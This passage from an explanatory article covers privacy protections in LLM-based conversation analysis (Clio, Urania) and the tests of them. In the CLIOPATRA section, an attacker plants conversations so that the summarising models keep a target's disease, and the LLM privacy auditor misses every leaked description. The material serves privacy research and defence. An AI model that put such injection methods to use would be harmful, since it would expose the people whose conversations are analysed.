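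A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and the ε values for the separate steps add up. The researchers compared Urania with a baseline, a simplified version of Clio, on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The table shows the fraction of the baseline's topics that Urania covered and how often a language model preferred Urania's summary of a conversation. The ε totals include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

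| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered | Urania's summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | ∞ | 0.91 | – |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.72 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.46 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.27 | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.08 | 64% |

Without noise, the keyword method covered 91% of the topics, so most of the loss comes from the noise. The researchers mainly blame the private clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest setting and only 300 at the strongest. Some cluster centres were so far from any data that their clusters contained no conversations. If the noise raises an empty cluster's measured size above the threshold, Urania gives it random keywords, so readers may see a topic that nobody discussed.

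The judge's preference for the private summaries is weak evidence that they were better. When a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The baseline put this under Russian language support, while Urania's description was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suspect that the judge favored broad descriptions because they seemed comprehensive, and that people would notice the lost detail.

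Even the "high privacy" setting is loose by the standards of differential privacy. With ε = 5, one conversation can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so for someone with ten conversations in the data, the exponent becomes 10ε. The researchers leave protection for whole users to future work.

Google has nevertheless used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies it to the text of prompts and emphasises that the method does not rely on a model redacting perfectly. Research on alternatives continues with *SHIP* (2026), which treats Urania as a differentially private version of Clio and uses it as one of five baselines.

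### What tests of leakage found

The Urania researchers also ran a small leakage test. They created 100 conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical matter, and ran each pipeline 200 times, leaving that conversation out of half the runs. They then tried to tell from the summaries whether it had been included. The AUROC was 0.58 for the Clio-like baseline and 0.53 for Urania. With 100 runs of each kind, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that a better attack might reveal more.

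*CanaryBench* (2026) plants known secret strings in artificial conversations and checks whether cluster summaries repeat them. This catches verbatim leaks without relying on a model to judge what is private.

The most serious published test is *CLIOPATRA*, in which Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of Clio. (Kairouz also helped develop Urania.) They targeted 100 artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which of 47 diseases the person has. The attacker can read the published summaries and add conversations to the data. The attacker writes these conversations to get them into the same cluster as the target's conversation and to make the summarising models keep details they should omit.

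The minimum cluster size gives little protection against this attack, because the planted conversations count towards it. The first layer was also weak. Depending on the models, 39% to 73% of the summaries of the target conversations contained the disease even before any attack. Clio's own figure of 1.5% is lower partly because most ordinary conversations contain nothing private. Clio's auditor also checks for identifying details, and a disease alone does not identify anyone.

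With 1,000 WildChat conversations in the data, the best attack identified the correct disease for 39% of targets when Claude models ran the pipeline and 81% when Qwen models did. A model that guessed from the known details alone was right for 22%. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a summary clearly matched, answered for 17% of targets with Claude and was always right. With Qwen, this attacker answered for 65% and was right 98% of the time.

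Larger datasets reduced the leakage. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude ran the pipeline, the cautious attack worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure represents only two of 100 targets, so the exact rate at that size is very uncertain, but a privacy guarantee would have to cover those two people as well.

Clio's auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a disease, even when they used Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave more than half of them the top score of 5. Its reasons were that the descriptions had no names or places and that age and gender are common information. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they can identify a person to someone who already knows a few facts about them. The earlier test, in which the auditor was 98% accurate, mostly measured whether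 it could recognise inserted names and addresses, which is easier.

The researchers then ran the attack on Urania, using the list of diseases as Urania's keywords, which is close to the worst case. With ε = 25, the cautious attacker's answers were right only 15–51% of the time, because the noise often put the wrong disease in a description. With ε = 50, they were right 58–100% of the time. In theory, ε = 25 guarantees almost no privacy, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion. Urania at that setting still protected against this attack much better than the auditor did, but it might not hold up against a different one.

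Fixed categories should also leak less private information, because they leave no free text in which a disease or a name could appear. OpenAI uses fixed labels and publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that rare labels could still expose someone and that planted conversations could inflate a group's size, but they did not test either claim.

### Anthropic's reply

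When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic commented on how feasible it was and acknowledged the general risk. It was considering better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access. Access limits became harder to rely on in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that three outside groups had used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, for their own studies. The groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic also published.

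Before publication, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description. The company also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the data and $1,000 in Claude credits, and two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in the cluster's description. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

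The audit does not test the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, because the Imperial team worked with finished summaries and could not plant conversations beforehand. Anthropic considered planted conversations separately and judged the attack too difficult to be worthwhile, because an attacker would not know the study's question or dates, and the conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Sampling is a real obstacle, since if a study includes 1% of conversations, a given target has only a 1% chance of being in it, and the attacker must plant about 100 times as many conversations to get the same number included.

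Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. This weakens Anthropic's argument about secrecy but not the one about sampling. For now, an attack on a particular person through a published study looks unlikely to succeed, but that depends on how Anthropic runs its studies, and Clio's design alone does not ensure it.

The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines made a similar distinction in *Research highlight*, a post about the attack written before the August release. Desfontaines thought Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. But the original paper had presented the design itself as private, without saying which attackers it was meant to resist. Anthropic has since specified those attackers, but it has also published the data, so one reason for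 thinking Clio could do without differential privacy no longer applies.

### Consent and access

None of these methods lets users choose whether a model reads their conversations. Anthropic conducts Clio's studies under a privacy policy that allows it to analyse aggregated, anonymised data, and it excludes business customers from these studies. For METR's study of the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the roughly 250,000 Claude conversations in each of the other two studies.

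Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that employees have no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research. The original paper specifies that most staff see only the clusters, but a few authorised people can open individual records in the secure environment where Clio runs. The help page also states that Anthropic may share aggregate results with outsiders and can link the results of safety runs to accounts. Those runs lack two of the four layers, so much of their privacy depends on who has access.

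Differential privacy would not change this. Urania notes that its guarantee covers only the published summaries, and the company still holds every conversation. The privacy and civil liberties experts whom Anthropic consulted about Clio raised the concern that governments might seek access to the data.
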